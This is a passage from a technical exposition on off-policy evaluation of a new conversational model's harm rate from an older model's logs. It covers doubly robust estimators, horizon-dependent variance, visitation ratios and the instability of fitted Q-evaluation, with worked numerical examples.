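where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's replies. The analyst starts at the last turn, works back to D₀, and averages D₀ over conversations. With Q̂ = 0 this is per-decision weighting again. In a conversation of fixed length the harm still to come depends on how many turns remain, so, as Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, note, Q̂ should take the turn number as an input.

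Expanding the recursion shows what the correction contains:

D₀ = V̂(S₀) + Σₜ γᵗ Wₜ × (Hₜ + γV̂(Sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ))

with V̂ = 0 after the last turn. The first term is the plug-in estimate. The bracket is the temporal-difference residual, which is the observed harm plus the discounted harm now predicted, minus the harm predicted before.

As with a single reply, the estimate has no bias if the logging probabilities are right and Q̂ comes from separate data. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) shows that if the probabilities are wrong, the bias is a sum over turns. Each term is the product of the error in that turn's probability, the error in Q̂, and the accumulated ratio of true to assumed probabilities on earlier turns. The last factor does not arise for a single reply. If the assumed probabilities are about 2% too low for the replies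 the target policy favours, the accumulated ratio is about 7 after 100 turns, so an error that would hardly matter for one reply can matter a great deal late in a long conversation.

Jiang and Li also work out the variance. Three kinds of randomness enter at each turn: which reply the logging policy happened to choose, whether that reply caused harm, and what came next. A perfect Q̂ removes the first kind. The variance per conversation that remains is

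Var(V(S₀)) + Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[ Wₜ² × Var(Hₜ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

and it still contains the squared weights. Q gives the average consequence of a reply, but one user drops the subject after a refusal and another escalates, and the weight magnifies that difference. If the residual variance is the same at every turn, m = 1.05 and γ = 1, the sum is 1.7 times as large over 20 turns as it would be with logs from the target policy itself. Over 200 turns it is about 1,800 times as large, even with Q known exactly.

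A better estimator cannot avoid this variance without further assumptions. Jiang and Li prove that when each state is the full history, observations and actions are discrete, and any reward comes at the end, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q. They also propose a variant that uses a fitted transition model to remove some of the variance caused by random transitions, but its bias grows with the error in that model. In simulated 22-step email exchanges with charity donors, where the transition model was almost perfect and the reward model was crude, this variant had the lowest error of the methods they compared. Few evaluators will have an equally good model of how users respond to a new assistant.

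The original experiments are encouraging, partly because the test problems suited the doubly robust estimate. In Mountain Car, a standard control task that Jiang and Li ran for 100 steps, the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than weighting in all four settings. Mountain Car is deterministic after the starting position is set, so nearly all the noise comes from the choice of action, which is the part that Q̂ can remove. The best case for an AI system would similarly be an agent in a reproducible sandbox with a deterministic grader. In the sailing task, which is random, a normalised form of weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimate in two of the four settings.

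### A limit for unbounded interactions

Jiang and Li, like Farajtabar and colleagues, approximate an infinite horizon by stopping after on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, stopping after exactly 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps leaves out 37% of the weight in the discounted rate, and leaving out only 1% takes about 460 steps. Discounting reduces the noise from late turns because the variance from harm at turn t is multiplied by γ²ᵗ. The total variance therefore stays finite only if γ²ᵗ shrinks faster than the squared weights grow.

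Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned this comparison into a limit on all regular estimators. They computed the efficiency bound when the chance of harm and of each next situation may depend on the whole history and may change over time. Apart from the variation in opening situations, it is (1−γ)² times the remaining variance above, summed over infinitely many turns. If the second moment grows by a constant factor m and the residual variance stays between two positive limits, the terms behave like (γ²m)ᵗ. The sum is finite only if

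γ²m < 1

At γ = 0.95, m must be below about 1.11, and at γ = 0.99 it must be below about 1.02. Under the second limit, a 50/50 choice at each turn can shift to at most 57/43. Above the threshold the bound is infinite, and no regular estimator can reach the root-n rate. Kallus and Uehara find the same bound whether or not the analyst knows the logging policy, so recording the exact logging probabilities does not help.

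In the running example, m = 1.10, and whether the bound is finite depends on γ. At γ = 0.95, γ²m is 0.993, and the analyst needs about 15 times as many conversations as with logs from the target policy. At γ = 0.99, γ²m is 1.08 and the bound is infinite. If replies are 1,000 tokens long and m = 1.01 per token, each turn multiplies the second moment by about 21,000, and the bound is infinite for every γ above 0.007.

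Meeting the threshold makes the bound finite, but the proof that a doubly robust estimator attains the bound relies on a stronger assumption. Kallus and Uehara assume that the weights themselves, not just their average squares, grow no faster than Cᵗ, with γC < 1. At γ = 0.99, C must be below about 1.01.

The bound depends on what the analyst assumes. If only the present state matters, but the rules may still change over time, a visitation ratio can stand in for the product Wₜ. This ratio compares how often the two policies reach a given state and action at turn t, and it often stays bounded when the product grows very large. If the rules also stay the same over time, the visitation ratio can replace the product altogether, and long conversations add information instead of noise. An estimator designed to work without these assumptions has the larger bound even when the process satisfies them.

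Treating the whole conversation as the state makes the process Markov by construction, as Rawat points out, but it does not remove the product of weights. The history includes every reply so far, so the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given history is that same product. To avoid it, an analyst needs a state that leaves out some of the past.

### Repairs and what they cost

Self-normalising divides each weight by the average weight at the same turn, which stops a log with unusually large or small weights from shifting the whole estimate. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) applied it to the doubly robust estimate. In the paper's simulations, the resulting estimator had the lowest mean squared error of all the estimators that used weights throughout, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

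Normalising the weights biases the estimate towards the logging policy's harm rate. With a single conversation, the normalised weight is always 1, so the average estimate is the logging policy's rate. It moves towards the target policy's rate as conversations accumulate. If the old model's rate is 0.002 and the new model's is 0.006, a small log will tend to make the new model look safer than it is. Thomas and Brunskill regard this kind of bias as sometimes desirable. That is reasonable when the aim is low average error, but the bias is awkward in a release decision where the dangerous mistake is missing an increase in harm.

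Even with normalised weights, the corrected estimate did worse than the model alone when the model was accurate. Random transitions keep the residuals away from zero, and large weights magnify those residuals. When the model could not represent the true process, the corrected estimate did better and kept improving while the model's error levelled off.

Thomas and Brunskill therefore combine weighting and the model in an estimator called MAGIC. It computes a family of estimates, each using weights for the first j turns and the model's predictions after that, and takes the weighted average with the smallest estimated mean squared error. They estimate the variance from the sample. Measuring the bias would require the true answer, so they approximate it by each estimate's distance from a confidence interval around the fully weighted one. In most of their simulations, MAGIC matched or beat the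 better of the two methods, and it did best where hidden information made the model wrong only early on. With a long horizon and a limited log, however, the interval is wide. A biased model estimate can then fall inside it and be treated as unbiased, so MAGIC relies on the model when the log has too little data to check it.

Analysts usually fit Q̂ to minimise prediction error, but Farajtabar and colleagues instead choose the Q̂ that minimises the variance of the final estimate. The two versions of Q̂ can differ a lot. In the running example, the true harm probabilities for a sensitive request are 0.10 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. Suppose Q̂ predicts 0.15 and 0.30. Its plug-in estimate for sensitive requests is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21, against a true value of 0.06. The average correction is 3 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.15 after a compliant reply and 0.5 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.15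 after a refusal, so the corrected estimate averages 0.06 in both cases. Although its predictions are badly wrong, this Q̂ removes the noise from the choice of reply as completely as the true probabilities would.

A Q̂ fitted in this way therefore reduces noise, but its predictions may not be usable as a forecast of harm. The method also assumes known logging probabilities, and over many turns the variance it minimises has to be estimated from the same squared weights that made the original estimate noisy. Lee and Paik extend the idea to unknown logging policies. They first fit the logging policy, then choose Q̂ to minimise the large-sample variance, accounting for the effect of the first fit. If the logging model is right, no other estimator in their class has a smaller large-sample variance. They still assume that the product of weights has a finite second moment at every turn of a fixed-length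 conversation.

### Estimating probabilities that are already known

Estimating the logging probabilities from the log can reduce the variance compared with using the recorded ones. Suppose the old model was expected to comply with 200 of 1,000 sensitive requests but by chance complied with 230, with harm in 23 cases. The new model complies with probability 0.6, so the true weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the estimated harm rate is 3 × 23/1,000 = 0.069. Using the observed compliance rate of 0.23 instead gives a weight of 0.6/0.23 = 2.61 and an estimate of 0.060, which is the true value. The estimated probability corrects for the surplus of compliant replies in this log.

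Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that in the one-response case, weighting by the observed frequency of each action in each context is algebraically the same as a doubly robust estimate that uses the average outcome for each context and action as q̂. They also explain an older puzzle about sequences: why estimating the probabilities from several past steps can lower the error even when the logging policy depended only on the current state. Each extra piece of history in the fitted model lets the estimated probabilities compensate for another chance imbalance. In large samples, a longer history therefore never increases the variance of ordinary or per-decision weighting.

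The cost is a bias that disappears with more data but can be large before then. For a history of k steps, the remainder in their error bound is proportional to

(k + 1) × C²ᵀ / n^(3/2)

where C is the largest one-step ratio the fitted policies allow. With C = 1.1, going from 20 turns to 100 multiplies this by about 4 million. It is an upper bound and may be far from the actual bias, but in simulations of a pole-balancing task Zhou and colleagues also found that estimated probabilities generally brought more bias than the true ones. They suggest choosing the history length by setting the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories.

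The gain also depends on the estimator. Using a longer history can reduce the doubly robust estimate's variance when Q is wrong, but doesn't change its large-sample variance when Q is correct, because no imbalance remains to be corrected. For estimators that use the ratio of visits at each turn in place of the product, adding history increases the variance because it reintroduces the product. A developer with exact token probabilities has little reason to replace them with estimates in long conversations. Estimation is more attractive for short exchanges with a few categories of reply, where the analyst has to estimate the category probabilities anyway.

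### Checking the weights

An analyst can inspect the weights before looking at a single harm label. The usual summary is the effective sample size at each turn,

ESSₜ = (Σᵢ Wₜ,ᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wₜ,ᵢ²

where i runs over conversations. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single conversation has all the weight. The largest weight as a share of the total is a useful companion: if one conversation has half the weight, the effective sample size cannot exceed 4. Both numbers can look better than they should, because they only reflect the weights that turned up. In the 1,000-token example, a log that happens to contain none of the very heavy replies has a flattering effective sample size and an average weight well below 1. The average weight at each turn therefore belongs in the same report, and a value far from 1 means that heavy conversations are missing, that one has dominated, or that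 the probabilities are wrong.

Covariate balance checks whether weighting makes groups comparable. After weighting by the inverse probability of the treatments received, patients with different treatment sequences should have the same average characteristics. If they don't, the treatment model may be wrong or there may be an unrecorded cause. Spear, Pope and Sebire tested this check in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, using hospital records of sepsis treatment, a common benchmark for this kind of evaluation, with up to 18 four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses.

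On held-out patients, weighting improved the balance for only about the first two steps. Weights at later steps grew so large that the variance calculations caused numerical overflow. Restricting the choice to five fluid doses extended the improvement to about four steps. Spear and colleagues could not tell whether the treatment models were biased or the check had become too noisy to use.

Clipping, which caps extreme weights, and self-normalising both seemed to solve the problem because balance improved at every step. Spear and colleagues found that the improvement was an artefact. Once every weight reaches the cap, they are all equal, so the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Self-normalising had a similar effect when very few patients shared a treatment sequence. Analysts should therefore run these checks on the raw weights.

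A simple version of the balance check for conversation logs is to compare the mix of opening requests before and after weighting by Wₜ. The mix should stay the same, because later replies cannot change the opening request. If 10% of conversations open with a sensitive request, but only 4% do after weighting by W₂₀, the weighted log no longer represents the new model's users.

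## The one-step correction for an infinite horizon

When the rules of a Markov process stay the same over time, the visitation ratio can replace the product of weights. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* therefore reweights single turns instead of whole histories.

The paper's example is a set of states arranged in a circle. Suppose the logging policy steps clockwise 70% of the time and the target policy steps anticlockwise 70% of the time. The weight of a 20-step history then has a second moment of about 83,000. But in the long run both policies spend the same share of their time in each state, so each step's weight is just the ratio for its direction, 0.7/0.3 for anticlockwise and 0.3/0.7 for clockwise, however long the run.

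### The visitation ratio

Let p(s, a) be the share of logged turns with state s and action a. Let d(s, a) be the same share for the target policy over a discounted run, in which turn t counts with weight (1−γ)γᵗ. The visitation ratio is

ω(s, a) = d(s, a) / p(s, a)

It averages 1 over the log, and multiplying each harm label by it gives the long-run rate: J(π) = E[ω(S, A) H].

The ratio is the product of a state part, d(s)/p(s), and the one-reply weight w(s, a). A server can store the probabilities that make up w, but no log contains d(s), because the target policy has never run. Exact reply probabilities were enough to remove the bias for a single response, but over an infinite horizon the analyst also has to estimate d(s)/p(s).

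What makes this possible is a balance between the flow into each situation and the visits to it. Imagine that after every turn the conversation restarts with probability 1−γ and continues with probability γ. A visit to state s′ is then either a restart or a continuation from the turn before:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the share of conversations that start in s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′ from s after action a, and the sum is over all states s and actions a. The target policy π chooses the action a′ in s′, so d(s′, a′) = d(s′) π(a′ | s′).

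An analyst does not know P, but the log contains samples from it. Multiplying the balance equation by any function f of state and action, summing, and writing d as ω × p gives

E[ ω(S, A) (f(S, A) − γ f(S′, A′)) ] = (1 − γ) E[ f(S₀, A₀) ]

The left side averages over logged turns, with A′ drawn from the target policy in the logged next state. The right side averages over opening states and the target policy's first actions. Everything except ω is in the log or can be obtained by running the target policy on logged contexts. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate the whole ratio from this relation without using the logging probabilities. The correction also works because of this identity. The next section covers fitting methods.

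There are two conventions for the denominator. Kallus and Uehara divide a discounted share by an undiscounted one, as here, so every logged turn counts equally. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* discounts both shares and then gives turn t of the log a weight of γᵗ. Combining the ratio from one convention with the average from the other gives a slightly wrong answer.

### A two-state conversation

Suppose an ordinary turn leads to a sensitive one with probability 0.02. In a sensitive turn, the target policy engages with the topic with probability 0.82, and the logging policy does so with probability 0.52. The next turn is sensitive if the policy engages and ordinary if it deflects. Under either policy, a sensitive turn causes harm with probability 0.06, and an ordinary turn never does. Conversations start with an ordinary turn, and γ = 0.99.

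Let x be the target policy's discounted share of sensitive turns. None of the restarts land there, so the balance equation is

x = 0.99 × [0.02(1 − x) + 0.82x]

which gives x = 0.0952. The true harm rate is 0.06 × 0.0952 = 0.00571.

In a long log from the old policy, 4% of turns are sensitive and the harm rate is 0.0024. A one-response evaluation would show no difference between the policies, because it keeps the logged contexts, where both policies cause harm at this same rate. The new policy is worse only because its sensitive spells last 5.6 turns on average instead of 2.1.

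| Kind of turn | Share of log | Discounted share under target policy | Visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9600 | 0.9048 | 0.94 |
| Sensitive, policy engages | 0.0208 | 0.0781 | 3.75 |
| Sensitive, policy deflects | 0.0192 | 0.0171 | 0.89 |

No turn's weight exceeds 3.75. If the analyst multiplied one-reply weights along each conversation, the second moment of the product would reach about 15 billion after 100 turns. The efficiency bound for estimators that allow for dependence on the whole history would be infinite.

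### Adding the correction

The infinite-horizon estimate has the same two parts as the one-response estimate:

Ĵ = (1 − γ) × average of V̂(S₀) + (1/n) Σᵢ ω̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) × (Hᵢ + γV̂(S′ᵢ) − Q̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ))

The first part is the plug-in estimate, averaged over opening contexts. The second is the one-step correction, which averages temporal-difference residuals over the n logged turns, weighting each by the visitation ratio. As before, V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. Unlike the product of weights in the fixed-length correction, the visitation ratio depends only on the current state and action, not on the turn's position in the conversation.

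For a language model, the analyst computes V̂(S′) by again sampling replies from the target policy, this time to the logged next context. No user has to respond to these replies. Van der Laan and Kallus note that drawing several replies instead of one reduces the sampling noise from this step.

Suppose the analyst's model of the two-state conversation is right except that it wrongly returns 7.3% of engaged turns to the ordinary state, so a sensitive conversation stays sensitive with probability 0.76 instead of 0.82. Solving the model's Bellman equation gives a value of 0.444 for an ordinary turn and 0.669 for a sensitive one, compared with true values of 0.571 and 0.860. The plug-in estimate is 0.01 × 0.444 = 0.00444, which is 22% too low.

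The log reveals the mistake in engaged turns. For these the model predicts a future harm of 0.706. What follows in the log is an average immediate harm of 0.06 and then, every time, another sensitive turn, worth 0.99 × 0.669 on the model's own valuation. The total is 0.722, so the residual averages 0.0163. It averages zero in ordinary and deflected turns, which the model describes correctly. The correction is therefore

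0.0208 × 3.75 × 0.0163 = 0.00127

and adding it to 0.00444 gives the true rate of 0.00571. The values 0.444 and 0.669 are still wrong. The correction repairs the harm rate without repairing the model.

If the analyst's ratio for sensitive turns is 20% too small, the correction adds 0.00102 and the estimate is 0.00546, which is 0.00025 too low. Weighting the harm labels by the same ratio, with no model, gives 0.00457, which is 0.00114 too low. An analyst who adjusted for the choice of reply but forgot that the new policy visits sensitive turns more often would use a weight of 1.58 for engaged turns. The correction would then recover less than half of the missing harm, and the estimate would be 0.00498.

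### Why one correct function is enough

To find the average error, hold ω̂ and Q̂ fixed and average over fresh turns. Let δ(s, a) be the expected residual after action a in state s:

δ(s, a) = E[H + γV̂(S′) | S = s, A = a] − Q̂(s, a)

Putting f = Q̂ into the balance identity gives

(1 − γ) E[V̂(S₀)] = E[ ω(S, A) (Q̂(S, A) − γV̂(S′)) ]

The left side is the average plug-in estimate. The true rate is E[ω(S, A) H], so subtracting one from the other gives

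J(π) − average plug-in estimate = E[ ω(S, A) δ(S, A) ]

The plug-in estimate thus falls short by exactly the average residual, weighted by the true ratio. The correction adds the average residual weighted by the estimated ratio, which leaves

average error = E[ (ω̂(S, A) − ω(S, A)) δ(S, A) ]

When the estimated ratio is 20% too small, ω̂ − ω is −0.75 on engaged turns. Multiplying this by the residual (0.0163) and the share of turns that are engaged (2.08%) gives −0.00025, the error found above.

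The average error is zero if ω̂ is right, whatever Q̂ is. It is also zero, whatever ω̂ is, if the expected residual is zero everywhere. In that case Q̂ satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so Q̂ = Q. The identity is exact, however large the errors in ω̂ and Q̂ are. Kallus and Uehara prove that, as the sample grows, the estimate converges to the true rate if the functions stay bounded and either fitted function converges to its true value.

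The two mistakes also have to occur in the same place to bias the estimate. In the example, a ratio that was far too high for ordinary turns would add noise but no bias, because the model's residuals average zero there.

A uniform mistake in Q̂ is especially easy to remove. If Q̂ is too high by 0.5 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.005, which would nearly double the harm rate in the example. Each residual is too low by 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the correction cancels the mistake if the estimated ratio averages 1 over the log, even if it is 1 for every turn. This is a good reason to rescale ω̂ so that it averages 1.

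Setting γ = 0 recovers the one-response formula. The next state drops out of the residual, Q becomes q, and d(s, a) becomes μ(s)π(a | s). If the opening contexts are the logged contexts, the state part of the ratio is 1 and ω reduces to w, so both the estimate and its average error match the one-response versions. If they differ, the state part remains because the analyst must adjust for the different mix of requests.

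### The influence function and the efficiency bound

The weight on each residual follows from asking how much one record should move the answer. If the chance of harm after action a in state s rises by a small amount ε, the long-run rate rises by d(s, a) × ε, because that is the share of turns affected. A log of n turns has about n × p(s, a) records of this kind, so one surprising record moves the estimated chance of harm there by its surprise divided by n × p(s, a). Its effect on the long-run rate is d(s, a)/p(s, a) times its surprise, divided by n. The same argument covers a surprising next state, whose effect on future harm is γV(S′). Together they give

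φ = ω(S, A) × (H + γV(S′) − Q(S, A))

Kallus and Uehara prove that this is the efficient influence function when the analyst knows the distribution of opening contexts. For n logged turns, the efficiency bound is then

(1/n) × E[ ω(S, A)² σ²(S, A) ]

where σ²(s, a) is the variance of H + γV(S′) after action a in state s. Knowing the logging policy doesn't lower this bound. Their estimator attains it with cross-fitting if the ratio is bounded, both fitted functions converge, and the product of their errors shrinks faster than the root-n rate.

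In practice the opening contexts are usually a sample too. Van der Laan and colleagues give the bound for N independent conversations of T turns each. On the scale of the long-run rate it is

(1/N) × [ (1 − γ)² Var(V(S₀)) + (1/T) E[ω² σ²] ]

so longer conversations reduce the second part but not the first.

In the two-state conversation, every opening is the same and E[ω²σ²] is 0.0187. Getting the standard error down to one-tenth of the true rate requires about 57,000 logged turns, or about a third as many if the logs come from the target policy itself. The randomness of the harm labels accounts for 93% of the variance, and the unpredictable move from ordinary to sensitive turns accounts for the other 7%.

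Van der Laan and colleagues show that the variance bound would still contain the squared ratio, ω², if an analyst knew every harm probability but not the transitions, or the transitions but not the harm probabilities. Even with a perfect harm grader, an estimate can therefore still have high variance if the logs poorly cover the states the new policy leads to.

The second part of the bound shrinks with the number of turns because each residual computed from the true Q averages zero whatever happened before it, so residuals from different turns are uncorrelated. If the influence of earlier turns also fades quickly enough, turns from one long conversation are nearly as informative as turns from separate ones, and Kallus and Uehara show that a single conversation can be enough. Since cross-fitting then has no other conversations to hold out, they cut the conversation into four consecutive blocks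 and evaluate each block with functions fitted on the block two positions away, which keeps the fitting data from adjoining the evaluation data.

This is an exception to the earlier rule that the number of conversations sets the sample size. It requires the state to contain everything relevant and Q̂ to be close to Q. If the state omits a user's persistence, for example, residuals within that user's conversation will tend to have the same sign, and counting turns instead of conversations will overstate the precision.

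### A parallel construction

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, derived a similar estimator differently. They add two estimates of the harm rate, the plug-in estimate and the average of the harm labels weighted by the estimated ratio. The sum counts the rate twice, so they subtract a third quantity, the bridge. The bridge is the same weighted average, but with each harm label replaced by the harm that the value function implies for that turn, V̂(S) minus the discounted value of the next state. The bridge would be a poor estimate by itself because it contains the errors of both fitted functions, but subtracting it leaves an average error that is again a product of the two functions' errors.

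Their version uses the value of a state, V, where Kallus and Uehara use the value of a state and action, Q. V̂ takes no action as input, so there is one less thing to model. But the estimator then requires correct reply probabilities, and Kallus and Uehara point out that it isn't efficient even when both functions are known exactly. This is because V̂ doesn't capture the difference between what follows engaging and what follows deflecting, so the random choice of reply still adds noise. In the two-state conversation, the form that Tang and colleagues analyse would have a variance per turn of about five times the efficiency bound.

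They also connect double robustness to linear programming. One can compute the harm rate by minimizing the average value at the start, subject to the condition that each state's value is at least its immediate harm plus the discounted value of what follows. Each condition has a multiplier, which measures how much the answer would change if the condition shifted slightly. At the solution, a state's multiplier is the target policy's discounted share of visits to it. The doubly robust estimate has the same average as the problem's Lagrangian, which is the objective plus each condition times its multiplier. The Lagrangian equals the true rate if either the values or the visit shares are right.

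If the opening contexts and the logged turns are separate samples and the fitted functions are held fixed, the variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the plug-in estimate plus the variance of the correction. The correction therefore always adds variance, and the reduction in bias may or may not justify it.

### Where the effective horizon enters

The discount factor affects the size of Q, the size of the ratio, and how hard each is to estimate.

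Q can be as large as the effective horizon, but the plug-in estimate multiplies it by 1−γ, which returns it to the scale of a rate. The correction has no such factor, and its residual contains the difference between two values of Q̂ that may both be large. If the error in Q̂ changes by 0.01 from one turn to the next, the residual is off by about 0.01, nearly twice the harm rate in the two-state example. The correction therefore depends more on Q̂'s accuracy about differences between successive situations than about the overall level of harm.

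Small errors also accumulate in Q̂. If the expected residual is the same at every turn, the error in Q̂ is 1/(1−γ) times as large. The faulty model is off by only 0.0163, and only on engaged turns, but it underestimates the value at the start of a conversation by 0.127.

The visitation ratio always averages 1, so a longer horizon does not have to make it larger. In the two-state conversation, the state part of the ratio for sensitive turns is 1.6 at γ = 0.9 and 2.4 at γ = 0.99. It never exceeds 2.5, however long the horizon, because sensitive conversations eventually return to ordinary and their share levels off.

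The state part of the ratio can become large when conversations can get stuck. Policy 2, from the comparison of harm rates at the start, has a 2% chance of escalation after each ordinary turn, and an escalated exchange never recovers. If 1% of logged turns are escalated, the state part of the ratio for them is 28 at γ = 0.95, 66 at γ = 0.99 and 95 at γ = 0.999, approaching 100 as γ approaches 1. At a ratio of 66, each escalated record counts 66 times, and the efficiency bound contains the square of the ratio. Reweighting single turns removes the growth that comes from multiplying weights, but the ratio is still large when the target policy often reaches states that are rare in the logs.

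Published bounds on the error in estimating Q also grow with the horizon. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) analyzes a version of fitted Q-evaluation that weights each regression by the visitation ratio. With unlimited data and the paper's default weights known exactly, the error is at most 1/(1−√γ) times that of the best available approximation to Q. This factor is about 39 at γ = 0.95 and 200 at γ = 0.99.

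Their 2026 paper separates two sources of error in a harm rate estimated with the ratio. Its bound on the error from an inadequate model class grows with the square root of the effective horizon, and its bound on the error from limited data grows in proportion to the horizon. Moving from γ = 0.95 to γ = 0.99 makes the horizon five times as long, so the bounds grow by factors of about 2.2 and 5. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) studies how to choose among candidate Q functions. In its bound, the error from estimating the ratio grows with the horizon to the power 3/2, or by a factor of about 11 for the same change in γ.

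These are worst-case bounds for particular methods, and the errors on a given log may be much smaller. But the bias of the corrected estimate depends on the product of two errors. If the bound on each error grows in proportion to the horizon, the bound on their product is 25 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.95, with the same log and models.

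## Fitting the value function and the visitation ratio

A log contains harm labels for replies but not values of Q or the visitation ratio. The analyst has to estimate both from one-step records, and the standard method for Q can fail even with unlimited data.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary regressions.

1. Start with a prediction Q̂₀, usually zero for every situation and action.
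2. For each logged turn i, compute the target Yᵢ = Hᵢ + γV̂ₖ(S′ᵢ), where V̂ₖ again averages Q̂ₖ over the target policy's replies.
3. From the chosen model class, take the function f with the smallest average of (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ, Aᵢ))² over the log, and call it Q̂ₖ₊₁.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new function, and stop after K rounds.
5. Average V̂_K over the opening contexts and multiply by 1−γ to get the plug-in estimate.

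The first round predicts immediate harm, the second predicts harm over two turns, and so on. In the earlier Policy 2 example, an escalated exchange never recovers and 10% of its replies are harmful. With γ = 0.95, exact regressions for that exchange give 0.10, 0.195 and 0.285 in the first three rounds and approach the true value of 2 as the rounds continue. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that K rounds estimate the harm over the next K turns, and the harm left out shrinks like γᴷ. At γ = 0.95, γᴷ falls to 1% after about 90 rounds.

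### How it can diverge

Jiang and Xie also restate a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regressions and a one-parameter model class that contains the true Q.

Under Policy 2, for example, an ordinary exchange escalates with probability 2% after each turn. Suppose Policy 2 produced the log, but the log contains only the first two turns of each conversation and the context that followed. No first turn is escalated and 2% of second turns are, so 1% of logged turns are escalated. The analyst keeps an earlier model's predictions and fits one parameter θ, adding θ to the predicted harm in an escalated exchange and 0.1θ in an ordinary one. Suppose also that the earlier predictions are exactly right, so the true Q is in the class, at θ = 0.

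If sampling noise pushes θ slightly above zero, the regression targets become too high. An escalated turn leads to another escalated turn, so its target is too high by 0.95θ. An ordinary turn's target is too high by 0.95 × (0.98 × 0.1θ + 0.02θ) = 0.112θ. Fitting the escalated turns would require the next θ to be 5% lower, but fitting the ordinary turns, whose predicted value is always 0.1θ, would require it to be 12% higher. Escalated turns are rare in the log, but a change in θ moves their predicted value ten times as much, so the two groups have almost equal influence on the squared error. The next θ is therefore 1.035 times the old one, and the error doubles about every 20 rounds. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.079, and the error grows about 2,000-fold in 100 rounds.

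Over a discounted run of Policy 2, 28% of turns are escalated. A regression on turns in those proportions would mostly fit the escalated ones and multiply θ by 0.954 each round, so the error would shrink toward zero. Van der Laan and Kallus trace the instability to the mismatch between these proportions and the log's. The Bellman update is stable when errors are weighted by how often the target policy visits each state, but the regression weights them by how often each state appears in the log. In this example, cutting conversations short was enough to cause the instability, even though the replies in the log were the target policy's own.

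### Bellman completeness

The usual assumption that rules out divergence is Bellman completeness. A model class is Bellman complete if putting any function from the class into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function also in the class. The class then contains the correct answer to every regression, and with enough data the rounds converge just as exact Bellman updates do.

The one-parameter class above is not complete. The update turns an adjustment of 0.1θ for ordinary turns and θ for escalated ones into 0.112θ and 0.95θ. The first is now 0.118 times the second, but in this class it is always 0.1 times the second.

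A smaller class containing only the true Q would have been complete, because the update maps Q to itself. Adding θ enlarged the class and broke completeness. Adding a second parameter, so that each kind of exchange had its own adjustment, would restore it. Jiang and Xie point out that this makes completeness unlike the conditions of ordinary prediction, where a richer class never worsens the best available fit. An analyst who suspects that completeness fails therefore can't count on a bigger network to fix it. Completeness does hold for a table with one entry per situation and action, and for linear models in some specially structured processes, but there is no practical way to confirm it for a network that reads whole conversations.

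Guaranteeing accurate evaluation from a reasonable amount of data requires some assumption beyond standard coverage conditions and a function class that contains the true Q. Van der Laan and Kallus cite a 2021 proof of this by Foster and colleagues.

A fitted estimate can also stabilize at a wrong value as logs accumulate, so stability is weak evidence that the estimate is right. *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (2024) describes a fitted method for estimating the whole distribution of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, with a model class that did not contain the true distribution, its error grew with the sample size because the method was converging to an answer far from the true one.

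### Balancing flows against test functions

The older methods for fitting the visitation ratio use the balance identity directly. When the log is weighted by the true ratio, its average of f(S, A) − γf(S′, A′) equals 1−γ times the average of f(S₀, A₀) for every function f. A wrong ratio violates this identity for some f. Minimax methods search a class of test functions for each candidate ratio's largest violation, then choose the candidate whose largest violation is smallest. DualDICE and minimax weight learning are two well-known examples.

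The choice of test functions determines which errors such a method can detect. In the two-state conversation, 4% of logged turns are sensitive, 2.08% are sensitive turns in which the old policy engages, and the target policy engages with probability 0.82. The candidate ω = 1, which leaves the log unweighted, passes the test if f is 1 everywhere, because both sides equal 0.01. It fails if f is 1 for engaged turns and 0 otherwise. The right side is then 0, because conversations open with an ordinary turn, while the left side is 0.0208 − 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.82 = −0.0117. An analyst who tested only constant functions could therefore accept ω = 1 and report the old policy's harm rate, 0.0024, instead of the target policy's, 0.00571.

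A guarantee generally requires the class to contain a function that matches each candidate's pattern of imbalance, up to scale. Van der Laan and Kallus note that this is itself a completeness condition, but for a separate class that the analyst can enlarge. A richer class also picks up noise and makes the search harder. Minimax methods for Q have a similar requirement, and Jiang and Xie say that the two-sided optimisation can be difficult to tune with neural networks.

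### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

In July 2026 van der Laan and Kallus published a method that fits the ratio by repeated one-sided optimisation and needs no test functions. It repeats the balance equation as an update:

new ratio = [ (1−γ) × share of openings + γ × share of next turns, after reweighting the log by the old ratio ] / share of the log

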